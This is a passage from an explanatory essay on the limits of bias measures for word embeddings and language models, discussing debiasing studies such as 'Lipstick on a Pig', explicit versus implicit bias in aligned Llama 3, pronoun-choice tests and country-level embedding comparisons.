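Task measures have similar problems. When Cao and colleagues varied GPT-2's sampling temperature between 0.5 and 1.0 for five prompts, the share of continuations that a classifier rated as negative changed from 4.6% to 15.6%. They also found that some of the test's prompts about religion were themselves toxic, which made the continuations more toxic for certain groups.

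Fine-tuning is another possible cause. It can overwrite an association or teach the model to ignore it, so a measurement taken beforehand may no longer describe the model. In its review of earlier work, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak correlations in some studies with fine-tuning and stronger ones with prompting, which fits this explanation. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept their word vectors frozen while training the systems, so the vectors still contained the associations. Training could at most have taught the rest of the system to ignore them.

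These explanations leave open whether associations in vectors affect behaviour, but a score too noisy to correlate with behaviour can't be used to predict it.

### Removing the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed why a low score is not evidence that a model is unbiased. They tested a remedy that Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed together with the gender direction. It removes every neutral word's component along that direction and makes neutral words equally close to both members of pairs such as "she" and "he". "Nurse" then scores zero on the gender direction by construction.

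Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female and 500 most male words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm, given no gender labels, split the edited vectors for these words into two groups that matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. In another experiment, a classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original lean of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy. Accuracy was higher, at 96.5%, for vectors from a different method, which trains GloVe to keep gender information in one removable dimension.

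The edit changes so little because gender is only a small part of most similarities. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.50, and each has a cosine of 0.30 with the gender direction, which is unusually high. Their shared gender component contributes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 to the cosine. Removing it lowers the cosine to (0.50 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.45. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

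The edited vectors also failed WEATs that used first names in place of words like "girl" and "brother". Female names were still significantly closer to family words, and male names to career words. A résumé-screening system could therefore still learn to favour men based on words that are stereotypically but not explicitly male.

The clusters recover more than stereotypes. The most male words included "rookie", "journeyman" and "training_camp", and the most female ones included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so the algorithm may partly have separated sport from clothing and childcare. But the experiment still shows that gender can be recovered from vectors that score zero, which is all it has to show. A low score means one particular pattern is absent. It is especially weak evidence if the developer has adjusted the vectors to lower that score.

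### "Aligned but Blind"

Vectors are an uncertain guide, but asking the model directly also has a limitation, since its answers depend on how one asks. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) points out that whether a bias is in a model's representations or its outputs is a separate question from how openly the model expresses it, so even a bias in the outputs can be covert.

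In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was post-trained to be an assistant. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to, say, "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with such words. An unbiased model should reject the explicit statements and link "black" with the negative word in half of the implicit tasks.

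| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with explicit statements | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Links "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit bias but greatly increased implicit bias. Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so the prompt doesn't trigger its safeguards against racism. They found support for this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. Replacing the hidden states for the two words with those from a text explicitly about race lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model further to treat the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%.

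The same explanation makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. If the model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may partly reflect the word's common use for gloomy or sinister things. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if people could plausibly read it as racial, which is reasonable for judging its effect on readers but not for finding out what the model associates with Black people. When the implicit prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the aligned 70B model chose the biased answer only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. Explicit bias didn't fall to near zero in every model either, since the aligned 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts.

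A polite answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an association. The surname study also shows this. GPT-5.4 Mini declined to infer status from a surname every time it had the option, but when forced to answer, it gave elite surnames 41 more points than common ones.

Static probes can't resolve the discrepancy between the explicit and implicit results. Post-training hardly changes Llama 3's embedding matrix, so the score for "black" is probably almost the same in the base and aligned versions. One measure of behaviour fell by 41 percentage points from the base version to the aligned one and the other rose by 27, so no single score for "black" could have predicted both changes.

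### One more sentence

Adding a single irrelevant sentence to a prompt can also change behavioural measures. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models fill in a missing "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". Half of the prompts listed the male pronoun first and half the female one.

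Four of the five models tended to choose "she" more often for roles that people rate as more feminine. The researchers then added a preceding sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning, which indicates the customer's gender but not the mechanic's. With this sentence added, the correlation with human stereotypes disappeared in nearly every case. In most models, the customer's pronoun now predicted the model's choice better than anything else, including the stereotype.

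Kumar and colleagues used a mathematical test to check whether each model's answers could be explained by a fixed leaning about mechanics that the extra pronoun merely pushes up or down. This explanation failed for 19 to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. The test is sensitive to wording, though. For GPT-OSS-20B, the explanation failed for more than a quarter of the pairs when the male pronoun came first, but for only 3% when the female pronoun did.

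A forced choice between two pronouns is artificial, and nobody has given people the same task for comparison. The result is still a problem for correlation studies, because the embedding row for "mechanic" is identical with and without the extra sentence. A static score could therefore correlate well with a model's behaviour in one version of the test and not at all in the other. Researchers have to specify the context as well as the task to predict behaviour.

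### Describing a society

Static probes can also be used to describe the people who wrote a text. This use avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether a model uses the associations or on what the model outputs. The score still has to measure a real association, and the association has to reflect something about the writers' society. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues criticise the use of WEAT to judge models but still consider it a good tool for examining bias in human texts.

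Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained a separate set of word2vec vectors on 2018 English-language tweets from each of 99 countries. In each set, they projected themed groups of words onto an axis from male to female terms and compared the results with official statistics on gender gaps.

Words about government, such as "minister" and "parliament", were closer to female terms in countries where women had more political power. This association explained 28% of the variation in an index of political empowerment (a correlation of about 0.53). The same words explained only 3% of the variation in education. Four sets of random words never explained more than 9% of the variation in any statistic, which suggests that the match between themes and statistics is not a coincidence.

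In a parallel analysis of the US states and Washington, D.C., words about threats were closer to female terms where women earned less relative to men. This association explained 51% of the variation in the pay gap. Friedman and colleagues connect it with a theory that men assert dominance when they feel threatened, but many other differences between states, such as income or religion, could explain the correlation equally well.

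The figures are probably somewhat too high. For each theme, the researchers used the gender statistics of a fifth of the countries to select the most predictive words, then tested those words on all the countries, including that fifth. English-language tweets are also a poor sample of public opinion in countries where most people speak another language. And the vectors may reflect events more than attitudes, since a country with a female prime minister will produce many tweets that mention "she" and "minister" together.
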